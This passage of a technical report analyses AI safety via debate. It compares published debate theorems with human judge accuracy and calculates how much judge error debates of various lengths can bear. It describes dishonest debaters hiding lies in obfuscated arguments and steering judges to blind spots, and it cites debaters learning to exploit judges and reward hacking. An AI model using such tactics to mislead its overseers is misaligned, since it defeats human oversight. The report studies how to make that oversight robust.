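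Human judges were 58 percent accurate in the technology debates, compared with 88 percent in Khan and colleagues' debates on reading-comprehension questions. Some of this gap is probably because Khan and colleagues' debates had quotations that were checked and judges who were selected and had practised, while the technology debates had neither.

Changing only the judge can reverse the effect of a debate. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to language models to judge, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training.

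Judge accuracy therefore depends on the judge, the question and the debaters, so neither 58 nor 88 percent is the accuracy of people in general. The direction of debate's effect generalizes better than the level of accuracy. Debate improved human accuracy on questions about both technology and COVID-19, while a single adviser gave no overall gain on either. To learn how accurate judges will be in a new use of debate, a developer would have to test them with questions and debaters like the ones they will face.

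## Finding what each theorem assumes about the judge

Most debate theorems don't state a required judge accuracy that could be compared with the 58 or 88 percent from the experiments. This is because they define the correct answer to a question as whatever a particular computation returns when a human oracle answers its small questions.

In the example of reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, the computation is the researcher's plan to find the studies, leave out those the oracle marks as flawed, and combine the results of the rest. If people would overlook the flaws in ten of the studies, the answer that includes those ten is correct in the theorem's sense, even if their flaws make it false.

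An accuracy threshold matters only when we want the true answer rather than the one that follows from human judgement. We then need to know how often people overlook a flaw and how many oversights would change the conclusion. Ten flawed studies may make no difference if a hundred sound ones agree, but one could change a close result, so no single accuracy threshold would suit every plan.

### Checking one step of a written-out argument

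In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to remove the 2018 theorem's requirement that debaters have unlimited computing power. In their version, the honest debater does little more work than it takes to carry out the plan, and the judge does far less. The dishonest debater can still have unlimited computing power.

Their simplest protocol uses a fixed oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of the computation. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it uses, and the judge checks only that step. In the ten-step arithmetic example, Alice would write out all ten results at once, Bob would name step 7, and the judge would multiply 75 by 3.

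If Alice's final result is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the ones before it, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If all her steps are right, the judge will approve whichever one Bob names. The honest side therefore always wins. The number of judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person supervising a model that drafts legal contracts would read only a few sentences of each contract. The theorem requires an argument that people could check in full if they had the time.

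The debaters have to know how the judge would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters can predict this from their training, so only the final check needs a real person. After training, nobody needs to judge, because users accept the answer of one debater, Alice, unless the other, Bob, finds a flaw in it.

In these theorems, a debater is honest if it reports what follows from the judge's answers, whether or not those answers are true. If the oracle is the judge who forgets to carry, an honest Alice has to write 215 at step 7, because if she wrote 225, Bob could win by naming that step.

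The theorem also covers cases where Alice proposes the plan herself and argues for it. People's answers then determine both what the plan returns and whether it is good.

Computer scientists can check long computations using only one prover and no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind these methods are false for computations that consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box. Two competing debaters make efficient checking possible again, but the protocol has to accept whatever answers the human judge gives.

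### When people give different answers

Another theorem in the paper covers a random oracle, which answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. The correct answer to the whole question is yes if the plan returns yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it does so less than one third of the time. The theorem doesn't apply if human answers make the plan return yes between one third and two thirds of the time.

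Small changes in the oracle's probabilities can add up over a long computation, and the theorem needs a limit on this. The limit is the Lipschitz constant, K. Compare the human oracle with any other oracle, and find the question on which their probabilities of answering yes differ most. Then:

change in the plan's probability of returning yes < K × (largest difference on any one question)

If a plan with a thousand small yes-or-no questions picks one at random and returns its answer, K is about 1. K can be 1,000 if the plan returns yes only when all thousand answers are yes. In that case, lowering each answer's probability of yes from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the plan's probability of returning yes from 100 to 37 percent.

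The debate goes through the plan one question at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so neither can control the result.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob can object to Alice's probability, which ends the debate and sends that one question to the judge. If he doesn't, they go on to the next question.

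If Bob never objects, the result is the answer to the last question, and no person judges anything. If he objects, the judge collects many human answers to the disputed question and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the two differ by at least the tolerance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the tolerance and the number of answers using d, which is 150K rounded up. The tolerance is 1/(4d), and the judge needs 192·d²·log 100 answers. The logarithm is the natural one, since the proof uses powers of e. For K = 1:

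d = 150

tolerance = 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points

answers needed = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

Suppose Alice says that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study, and Bob objects. About 19.9 million people, or fewer people answering repeatedly and independently, must then assess the study. Alice wins if they find a clear flaw between 74.83 and 75.17 percent of the time.

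The tolerance has to cover errors in two estimates, Honest Alice's probability and the judge's sample, each of which can be off by up to 1/1,200. The published number of answers keeps the risk of a larger sampling error below 2 percent, but it comes from a conservative inequality. A normal approximation gives about two million answers for the same precision and risk, which is still very large because the estimate has to be so precise.

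The number of answers needed from the judge also grows with the square of K. For K = 10, the tolerance is 1/6,000 and the number is about two billion. People could instead carry out the whole plan once, with one judgement per question, so with the published constants and K = 1, a debate in which Bob objects saves human work only if the plan has more than about 20 million questions. The theorem is better read as a proof that the number of judgements need not grow with the length of the argument than as a design for an experiment.

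In return, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 (completeness), and a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 (soundness). These bounds reflect that the plan itself may return the right answer only two times in three, and that the proof allows for a small further loss from imprecise probabilities and unlucky samples, so they aren't judge accuracies. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result strengthens the guarantee. With 101 independent debates, the majority would be wrong at most about 2 percent of the time.

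The tolerance of 1/600 limits the difference between Alice's stated probability and the actual share of people who answer yes, not how often people can be wrong. If 75 percent of people would wrongly find a flaw in a sound study, Alice has to say 75 percent, and she loses if she says 0. The theorem allows any amount of disagreement between people, but it doesn't compare their answers with the truth.

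Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the random oracle as a partial answer to the problem of fallible judges. Asking several people the same question, for example, helps with random errors but not with systematic ones. The authors leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. They suggest studying errors on an arbitrary but limited set of questions and on a randomly selected set. The arbitrary set seems harder, because a dishonest debater could steer every debate towards it.

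The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very precisely. With K = 1, they must predict the share of people who would answer yes to any question in the plan, with an error of no more than about a twelfth of a percentage point. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate the abilities of AI systems, and asks whether approximate predictions would be enough.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a proof of the random-oracle theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The verified version covers correctness and counts only oracle queries towards running time. It defines K for the particular question under debate instead of the worst possible question, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Some of its constants differ from the published ones, and the paper recommends trusting the verified ones. The Lean proof confirms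 that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that people behave like the oracle.

### A debate about probabilities

Writing out a whole argument can take a great deal of work. Alice can do less by splitting her claim into parts, picking one, splitting that again, and continuing until she reaches a question small enough for the judge to answer. But a dishonest Alice can split a claim so that nobody can find the false part.

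Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

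*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with this problem by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses which part to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find a range where he is badly wrong, and she earns very little.

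This protection puts honest provers at a disadvantage, because Bob can be slightly too doubtful about every part of a true argument. An argument's stability, ρ, is the factor by which such errors can grow when the parts combine into one conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example about drug trials in which ρ is 4.

An example with eight trials gives this value. Alice claims that a drug works because all eight found a benefit, and her conclusion would survive one failed trial but not two. All eight did find a benefit, but Bob gives each only a 99 percent chance of having found one. He can do the most damage by claiming that the trials fail in pairs, with a 1 percent chance that trials 1 and 2 both failed, a separate 1 percent chance for trials 3 and 4, and so on. The four pairs add up to a 4 percent chance that the conclusion is false, so an error of 1 percentage point on each trial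 becomes an error of 4 points on the conclusion. If the conclusion depended on all eight trials finding a benefit, ρ would be 8.

Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim before she reaches a question for the judge. If her argument is stable and she can answer every part of it, her average payoff from telling the truth is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and one split, this is 1/16.

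The drug example shows why. Alice can earn 1/16 for her opening answer, up to 1/4 for catching Bob in an inconsistency, and up to 1 when the judge answers. If Bob is honest, he says from the start that the drug certainly works, so Alice earns only the 1/16.

Suppose Bob lies and says the drug certainly doesn't work. Alice loses the opening 1/16 and says his probability is too low. Bob then has to give a probability for each of the eight trials, and each probability is too low by some amount e. Since ρ is 4, these probabilities imply at least a 1 − 4e chance that the drug works, which contradicts his opening estimate of zero. Alice earns at least a quarter of that, or 1/4 − e, for the inconsistency. She then sends one trial to the judge, who confirms the benefit, and she earns another e. Her total is at least 1/4 whatever e Bob chose, so Bob loses more by lying than by being honest.

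The judge is again a fixed oracle whose answers are true by definition. It answers only once per debate, but the stakes are highest on that answer. Suppose Bob was honest, Alice called his probability too low, and the judge wrongly denied that a trial had found a benefit. Alice would lose 1, 16 times what she earned for being right about the drug. The theorem rules out this error because the judge's answer defines whether the trial found a benefit.

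The honest payoff shrinks with more splits. Three splits into eight parts produce 512 small questions, and with ρ = 4 the honest payoff is 1/256. If ρ were 8, it would be 1/4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gives a useful signal, which is 64 for ρ = 4 and 512 for ρ = 8. Each debate requires a human judgement.

A dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument or parts that nobody can answer. If Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice, he can keep her average payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. But a true claim can fail if its only good argument is unstable, as may happen when every step of a mathematical proof is essential.

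These results are about average payoffs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove that the judge can tell which debater is right on every question. The judge doesn't choose between Alice and Bob, so nothing in the protocol corresponds directly to the judge accuracy that experimenters report.

The authors corrected the paper in July 2026, and the account above follows the corrected version. The earlier version required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank every time the parts were combined. It limited Bob's error on each part given the outcomes of the earlier parts, which rules out failures in pairs. Under that limit, errors of 1 percent in the drug example would give only a 0.3 percent chance that two or more trials failed. The corrected version limits only Bob's overall error on each part, so it has to allow for failures in pairs, and ρ can now be 4. The guaranteed honest payoff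 used to depend on the length of the question and is now 1/ρ^(d+1). The assumptions about the judge did not change.

A further theorem in the paper concludes that if training succeeds, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Here ε limits the share of questions on which Alice can't answer every part, the share on which her argument isn't stable, and how far the debaters fall short of ideal play. It is different from the per-step error. With ε at 1 percent, these shortfalls add up to at most 5 percent, and Alice is right on more than 95 percent of questions. The calculation doesn't allow for judge error, and the authors leave protocols for systematic human error to other work.

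### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is about how much the judge has to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to settle a yes-or-no question correctly through debate. This number is at most log₂ s + 3 for a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer.

For a million gates, this gives the 23 bits mentioned earlier: about 20 for the number of the gate Bob disputes, and three for the output and two inputs Alice wrote down for it. The judge could not read many fewer, because deciding a question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

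The correct answer in this theorem is the circuit's real output, regardless of human opinion, so the verifier could be wrong. The proof assumes that it reads every bit correctly. If the verifier misread Bob's gate number, an honest Alice would still win, because all her gates are correct. But if she had lied about a single gate, the verifier would check the wrong one, find it correct, and let her win.

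The paper also considers a verifier that chooses at random which bits to read and is wrong up to a third of the time. Its mistakes come from the random choice of bits, and it still reads each one correctly, so this error rate doesn't allow for human error. The paper lists replacing the verifier with a human oracle as an open problem. The number of bits read isn't a count of human judgements either, since a person would read all the bits of a gate number at a glance.

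### The assumptions compared

The table includes the 2018 theorem for comparison.

| Theorem | Model of the judge | Judgements needed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Limited but error-free | One small question per debate | Not allowed |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed oracle | Always gives the same answer to the same question | One per debate, however long the argument | Count as correct; errors on some questions are an open problem |
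| Doubly-efficient debate, random oracle | Answers yes with a set probability, independently each time | None if Bob doesn't object; about 19.9 million × K² if he does | The share of people who answer yes counts as correct; errors on some questions are an open problem |
| Prover-estimator debate, corrected version | Always gives the same answer to the same question | One per debate, over roughly ρ^d debates for a useful training signal | Count as correct; systematic error left to other work |
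| Debate Query Complexity | A program that reads bits | At most log₂ s + 3 bits | No misreading allowed; human oracles are an open problem |

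## Calculating the error that a debate of a given length can bear

The theorems set no limit on how often a judge can be wrong about the truth, but we can use their rules to calculate an error budget, the largest per-step error at which the whole debate still reaches a chosen reliability. For a ten-step argument, the budget ranges from about 3 or 4 percent to 33 percent. For a hundred steps, it ranges from under half a percent to 33 percent.

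The budgets below are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the papers. They assume every small question has a true answer that doesn't depend on the judge. They also assume the honest debater makes no mistakes, so every wrong result comes from the judge.

Calculating a budget also requires a target accuracy. No single target suits every use, because in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* the error rate that a developer can accept depends on where the system will work. The target here is two thirds, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a plan to be right more than two thirds of the time in their random-oracle theorem. This is a low standard, and a target of 95 percent would cut the budgets to about a seventh of their size.

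The calculation tests two error rates, 12 percent from Khan and colleagues' debates and 16 percent from Michael and colleagues' debates between people. Both are error rates for whole debates, so the results show only what would follow if judges were wrong that often on a single step.

### Judging every step

Suppose a judge checks a whole argument one step at a time, and the conclusion is right only if every judgement is right. If the argument has T steps and the judge errs on each one independently with probability ε, then:

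chance that every judgement is right = (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 12 percent, this is 28 percent for ten steps and about 3 in a million for a hundred. With ε at 16 percent, it is 17 percent for ten steps. Setting the chance to two thirds and solving for ε gives the budget:

ε = 1 − (2/3)^(1/T)

For a judge to have at least a two-thirds chance of checking every step correctly, the error rate per step can be at most about 4.0 percent for ten steps, 0.40 percent for a hundred and 0.04 percent for a thousand. Making the argument ten times longer cuts the allowed error rate to about a tenth. A judge who errs 12 percent of the time can check up to three steps at that standard, and a judge who errs 16 percent of the time can check up to two.

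These figures assume that errors are independent. A judge who is either alert for all ten steps or distracted for all ten would get every step right 88 percent of the time at ε = 12 percent. The chance of at least one error is highest when no review contains more than one, and it then equals T × ε. An error rate of 1/(3T) per step, or 3.3 percent for ten steps, therefore keeps that chance to at most one third, however the errors are related.

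Without debate, a person would have to work through an argument like this. A judge may also be doing so when trying to follow a long chain of reasoning in a free-form debate that never narrows, but none of the debate theorems requires it.

### Judging only the disputed step

Debate can remove T from the calculation by sending only the disputed step to the judge. If the judge errs at random with probability ε, the honest side loses with probability ε. At an error rate of 12 percent, the honest side wins 88 percent of the time, and the error budget is 33 percent, however many steps the argument has.

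A stricter target of 95 percent reliability allows an error of only 5 percent, so the two test error rates, 12 and 16 percent, are now too high even in this favourable case.

The debaters choose which step the judge sees, so ε has to be the error rate on the hardest step. Suppose in the ten-step arithmetic example the judge errs 1 percent of the time on nine of the steps and 30 percent of the time on the multiplication at step 7. The average is 3.9 percent, but a lying Alice would put her mistake at step 7, and a dishonest Bob facing an honest Alice would challenge her there. Either of them would win 30 percent of the time. A judge who checked all ten steps would err at least once 36 percent of the time, so the debate is only slightly more reliable than a full review.

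Systematic errors, like those of the judge who never carries, are the extreme version of this problem. To calculate a budget, suppose that a judge systematically misjudges a share ε of all possible steps, that these steps are scattered at random through arguments, and that a dishonest debater can recognise them and steer the debate to any of them. The dishonest debater then wins whenever the argument contains at least one:

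chance of at least one misjudged step = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

The chance that the judge would get at least one of ten steps wrong is 72 percent at ε = 12 percent and 83 percent at ε = 16 percent. The honest side wins only if the judge would have been right about every step, so the judge's error rate can be at most 4.0 percent for ten steps and 0.40 percent for a hundred, the same limits as when the judge rules on every step. Although the judge answers only one question, the dishonest debater has already searched all the steps for one that the judge would get wrong.

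Even low error rates are a problem if arguments are long. If people are systematically wrong about one step in a thousand, a thousand-step argument contains at least one such step 63 percent of the time.

The 72 percent is the share of ten-step arguments in which the judge has at least one blind spot. In these, a dishonest debater can win even if the same judge hears the debate many times. In the other 28 percent, the judge has no blind spot and the honest side always wins.

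This formula overestimates the failure rate if debaters don't know all of the judge's blind spots. If they recognise only half of them, the failure rate for ten steps at ε = 12 percent falls from 72 to 46 percent. The formula also overestimates it if blind spots cluster. A judge who never carries digits when multiplying may be wrong about every multiplication in one argument and about nothing in another, so ten steps don't give ten independent chances of error. If the judge were wrong about either all the steps of an argument or none, the failure rate would be 12 percent.

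It is uncertain how good trained debaters would be at finding blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debaters trained to win over human judges are under similar pressure, so the pessimistic formula probably becomes more accurate as the debaters improve.

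Length again does not affect the calculation if ε is measured on the questions that trained debaters end on. UK AISI points out that developers can always see these questions, because they follow from the debaters' behaviour. The judges' error rate on them would already include the effect of steering, and it would equal the failure rate at any length. T is needed only to convert an error rate on ordinary steps into one on the steps that debaters pick.

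### Limiting how much one answer matters

In the random-oracle debate, human error matters to the extent that wrong answers change what the plan returns, and the Lipschitz constant K limits how much they can change it.

To turn K into a budget, compare real people with an imaginary oracle that always gives the true answer. The largest difference between them on any one question is the highest error rate on any question, so this is ε. If the plan always returns the right result when it gets true answers, then with human answers:

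chance that the plan is wrong < K × ε

The plan is right more than two thirds of the time if ε is at most 1/(3K). This limit is 33 percent for K = 1, 3.3 percent for K = 10 and 0.33 percent for K = 100. Both test values are within the limit for K = 2 (16.7 percent) but exceed the limit for K = 3 (11.1 percent).

A plan may also go wrong when every answer is true, for example because it relies on a random sample. If it is right 90 percent of the time with true answers, human error can lower that rate by at most the difference between 90 percent and two thirds. The largest allowable human error is then 23 percent for K = 1 and 0.23 percent for K = 100.

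A debate's length affects the error it can bear only if K grows with that length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that K grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. With a thousand questions, a plan that needs every answer to be yes reaches that limit and can bear an error of about 0.03 percent. A plan that picks one question at random keeps K at about 1 and can bear an error of 33 percent.

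Most useful plans probably lie between these two. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this kind of debate is appealing because the number of human answers grows more slowly than the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives that saving only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the error budget would be 0.33 percent if K equaled the square root of T, which is 100, and 0.003 percent if K equaled T.

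The calculation is very conservative about systematic errors because ε is the error rate on the worst question. If everyone gets a single question wrong, ε is 100 percent and the formula guarantees nothing, even if the plan almost never asks that question. Take the plan that picks one of a thousand questions, and suppose the true answer to all of them is yes but everyone gets the same ten wrong. The plan returns the wrong result only 1 percent of the time. Neither debater can steer it towards those ten questions, because both contribute to the random numbers. But if Alice writes the plan herself, she could choose one that relies on those ten.

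### Combining parts into a conclusion

When Alice splits a claim into parts, stability (ρ) limits how much the errors grow as the parts combine again. If each part is wrong with probability ε, the claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. After d splits:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ^d × ε

The error budget is therefore 1/(3ρ^d). With ρ = 4, it is 8.3 percent after one split, 2.1 percent after two and 0.52 percent after three. If each of the three splits produced eight parts and the conclusion needed all 512 answers to be right, the budget would be about 0.07 percent, so stability makes it eight times larger.

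Each extra level divides the error budget by ρ, so the levels must be counted correctly. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice splits a claim d times before the judge answers, so errors pass through d combinations. But their formal definition of a decomposition numbers its levels from 0 to d and then combines the top level once more, which makes d + 1 combinations. With d = 3, that gives four combinations and a budget of 0.13 percent.

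Alice's guaranteed payoff for honesty gives a second way to check the scale. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 it is 1/256, or 0.39 percent of the most she can win or lose on the judge's answer. In the proof, Alice says that Bob's probability for a true claim is too low even when Bob has honestly given it 100 percent. This costs her nothing if the judge is right, but she loses 1 if the judge wrongly rejects the claim. Her average payoff against an honest Bob is therefore:

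1/256 − ε

This is negative once ε exceeds 0.39 percent, and at 12 percent it is about −0.12, a loss 30 times as large as the guaranteed payoff. The rules also let Alice avoid this loss by saying that Bob's probability is about right. So when the judge has a 12 percent error rate, the proof no longer shows that honesty is a winning strategy, though honesty isn't necessarily a losing one.

The protocol by Li and colleagues can bear a similar amount of error, although errors add up differently in it. Bob can win by showing that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise he picks one part at random, using probabilities that make him likely to find a false one. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support an assumption, when in fact most don't. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers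 she says support the assumption, he finds a misreported one at least a quarter of the time.

After three splits like this, one debate exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Exposing it with a probability of two thirds takes 70 debates, each of which can end with a human judgement. If a single rejection is enough for Alice to lose, an honest Alice wins only if all 70 judgements are correct. For her to win two thirds of the time, ε can be at most 0.58 percent. If ε is 12 percent, she wins about 1 time in 7,700.

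All the budgets based on ρ^d assume that errors fall in the most damaging pattern. Independent errors are much less harmful at low error rates. In the drug example, the conclusion is wrong only if the judge errs on at least two of the eight trials. If the errors are independent, then:

chance that the conclusion is wrong = 1 − (1 − ε)^8 − 8ε(1 − ε)^7

Suppose every claim in the argument depends on eight true parts in this way. The table shows how often the conclusion would be wrong.

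| Error on each small question | After one split | After two splits | After three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 12% | 25% | 63% | 99% |
| 16% | 37% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

If the judge's error rate ε is below about 4.2 percent, errors shrink with each split and the judge can support an argument of any depth. Above that threshold, errors grow and the judge fails after a few splits. The limit for three splits is 6.3 percent, about 12 times the 0.52 percent limit for the most damaging pattern of errors. Whether errors are related can therefore matter as much as how deep the argument is. An error rate of 12 percent exceeds both limits.

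### Reading the location of a mistake

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier reads about 23 bits for a circuit of a million logic gates, mostly to find the gate that Bob disputes. If the verifier misreads each bit with probability ε and any misread bit could spoil the result, the chance of failure is at most 23ε. Keeping that bound to 1/3 limits ε to 1/69, or about 1.4 percent. If the misreadings are independent, the limit is 1.7 percent, and a verifier with an error rate of 12 percent would read all 23 bits correctly 5 percent of the time.

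The size of the computation has little effect on the error budget because Bob identifies a gate by its number, and even a large number has few digits. A circuit of a billion gates needs 33 bits, so making the computation a thousand times larger lowers the budget only from 1.4 to 1.0 percent.

Another protocol in the same paper tolerates much less error when circuits are deep. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns choosing which connection to follow back, until they reach an input. Like the first protocol, this one narrows the dispute to one place, but the verifier has to read every turn, so the number of bits it reads is the circuit's depth plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is 1,001 bits, and the error budget is 0.03 percent.

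The same could happen in the halving game from the arithmetic example. For a million steps, Alice gives 20 intermediate results before the judge checks the last step. If a person also had to check each of those results, they would make 21 judgements, and the budget would be 1.9 percent with independent errors. Software could keep track of the halving and look up a gate by its number. The person would then answer one small question, and the budget for random errors would return to 33 percent.

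### Comparing the budgets

The table compares each budget with the two test values. "No guarantee" means that the formula doesn't rule out a failure rate of 100%, although the actual rate may be much lower. The figures for K leave out the small losses from the debate itself.

| How errors add up | Example | Budget for two-thirds reliability | Chance of a right result at 12% error | Chance of a right result at 16% error |
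|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks every step, independent errors | 10 steps | 4.0% | 28% | 17% |
| Judge checks every step, independent errors | 100 steps | 0.40% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Judge checks the disputed step, random errors | Any length | 33% | 88% | 84% |
| Judge checks the disputed step, systematic errors, free steering | 10 steps | 4.0% | 28% | 17% |
| Judge checks the disputed step, systematic errors, free steering | 100 steps | 0.40% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
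| Plan limits the effect of each answer | K = 1 | 33% | At least 88% | At least 84% |
| Plan limits the effect of each answer | K = 100 | 0.33% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Parts combine, most damaging pattern | ρ = 4, one split | 8.3% | At least 52% | At least 36% |
| Parts combine, most damaging pattern | ρ = 4, three splits | 0.52% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| One rejection in 70 debates is decisive | ρ = 4, three splits | 0.58% | 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
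| Verifier reads 23 bits | One million gates | 1.4% (1.7% if independent) | 5% | 2% |

A longer debate has a smaller error budget when each extra step adds another place where a single error can decide the result. This happens when the judge has to check every step, or when a debater can search every step for one of the judge's blind spots. It doesn't happen when the judge's errors are random and only one step reaches the judge, because the judge then has only one chance to be wrong.

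Two arguments of the same length can also tolerate very different amounts of judge error. Li and colleagues compare a claim that two thirds of the papers on a topic support an assumption with a claim that 50 out of 99 do. Suppose there are 99 papers in each case, and a judge has an independent 12 percent chance of misclassifying each paper. If 66 papers support the assumption, the judge's count shows a majority more than 99.9 percent of the time. If only 50 do, it shows a majority about 55 percent of the time.

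## Deciding whether a reported accuracy can stand in for per-step error

The error rates of 12 and 16 percent come from whole debates, so they can't stand in directly for the per-step error ε. Differences between a whole debate and a single step can make these rates too high or too low as estimates of ε. An accuracy of 88 percent is compatible with an error of 2.5 percent on each point in a debate, or of more than 25 percent, depending on how judges reach their verdicts.

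### One verdict on many points

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges assessed full transcripts instead of the single component that the original proposal requires. A transcript contains many claims, and the verdict depends on how the judge combines them.

Suppose a debate turns on five points, and the judge errs on each one independently with the same probability. If a single mistake leads to the wrong verdict, a judge who is right in about 88 percent of debates errs on 2.5 percent of points. But if the judge sides with whoever seems to win most of the points, the judge can err on 26.5 percent of them and still be right in about 88 percent of debates. Using the 12 percent error rate for debates as the error rate for single points therefore overstates the latter when every point is essential and understates it when the points support each other. Debates about stories probably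 contain some of both, since several quotations can support the same answer, but one passage can also settle the question.

The judges also followed a more forgiving rule than the original proposal, in which a debater caught in a lie loses. Michael and colleagues asked judges only to decide which answer was marked correct, because even an honest debater can misread the story. In 8 percent of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Under the original rule, those rulings would have been correct.

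People may well do better on a small step than on a whole debate, because a judge with one claim to check is less likely to overlook a clear argument. Judges did so in 38 percent of the wrongly judged human debates in that study. But a judge checking a small step can still select the wrong answer by accident. In 4 percent of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge's explanation showed that they had meant to choose the other answer. That is about 0.5 percent of all the debates, already more than the 0.40 percent budget for checking a hundred steps.

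Researchers could measure both quantities in one experiment. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes a debate in which human judges rate the truth of each subclaim on a slider, and their confidence in that rating, before they choose a winner. If the right answer for every subclaim were known, researchers could calculate the judges' error rate on subclaims as well as the usual accuracy. The proposal also includes a third AI agent that flags subclaims likely to exploit human biases, so the results would apply to judges who have such help.

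### Debaters who fall short of best play

The theorems' guarantees hold against every opponent, but an experiment measures only how often the honest side beat the liars who took part. With the same judge and honest debater, the success rate against the best possible liar can't be higher than the measured rate and may be much lower.

Mistakes by the honest debater make the reported accuracy too low. In 67 percent of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. If better quotations had corrected all of those verdicts, the error rate would have been 4 percent instead of 12. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the same calculation for missing evidence lowers the error rate from 16 to about 8 percent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because many of these debates had other problems too.

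No similar estimate exists for mistakes by the dishonest side. Michael and colleagues explain that to find such a mistake, a researcher would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have failed to answer it. They expect finding the strongest lies may become practical only with AI systems that debate well.

Their debaters were fairly skilled, since 15 of the 19 participants had at least a year of experience in competitive debating. The AI debaters had no comparable preparation. Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts, a very small search compared with training a model over many debates. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 without any debate training, and had to instruct each debater to argue consistently because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position.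 A judge could probably face debaters who are better at deception than these.

Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that trained debaters. Wells and colleagues used a weaker language model as the judge and found that accuracy on math problems rose, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. So training can help the honest side, the dishonest side or both, and accuracy with untrained debaters doesn't show which side training will help more.

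### Average error and worst-case error

An accuracy of 88 percent could mean that judges err 12 percent of the time on every question, or that they err 96 percent of the time on one question in eight and never on the others. In the second case, a dishonest debater who can steer the judge to one of those questions wins 96 percent of the time, whereas choosing the question gains the debater nothing if the errors are spread evenly.

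The error total in Khan and colleagues' study could have come from mistakes spread across many questions or concentrated in a few. Judges gave about ten verdicts on debates about each of the 47 questions, and about 57 of these verdicts were wrong. The total would be roughly the same if every judge had been wrong on the same six questions and right on the rest.

Pooling the verdicts helps distinguish the two patterns. If every judge had an independent 12 percent chance of error on each question, a majority of six judges, with ties broken at random, would be right about 98.6 percent of the time. If every judge had instead been wrong on the same six of the 47 questions, the majority would be right 87 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues' pooled verdicts, weighted by confidence, were right 95 to 98 percent of the time, so most of the errors were probably spread out. The remaining 2 to 5 percent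 is one or two questions.

If people were systematically wrong about even one or two steps in 47, those errors would use up roughly half to all of the 4.0 percent budget for a ten-step argument with free steering, and would be at least five times the budget for a hundred steps. The true share of blind spots could also be higher, because Khan and colleagues leave open why pooling helped. It may have cancelled out judges' mistakes, or it may have cancelled out the honest debaters' mistakes. In the second case, the improvement is weaker evidence of how often judges share a blind spot.

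Judges also differ in accuracy, which an average does not show. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, overall accuracy was 84 percent, but every judge in the better half was right at least 90 percent of the time. The overall figure is a fair guide if the developer assigns judges at random, but too optimistic if a debater can recognise a weak judge and adapt to them.

### Questions people meet and questions debaters choose

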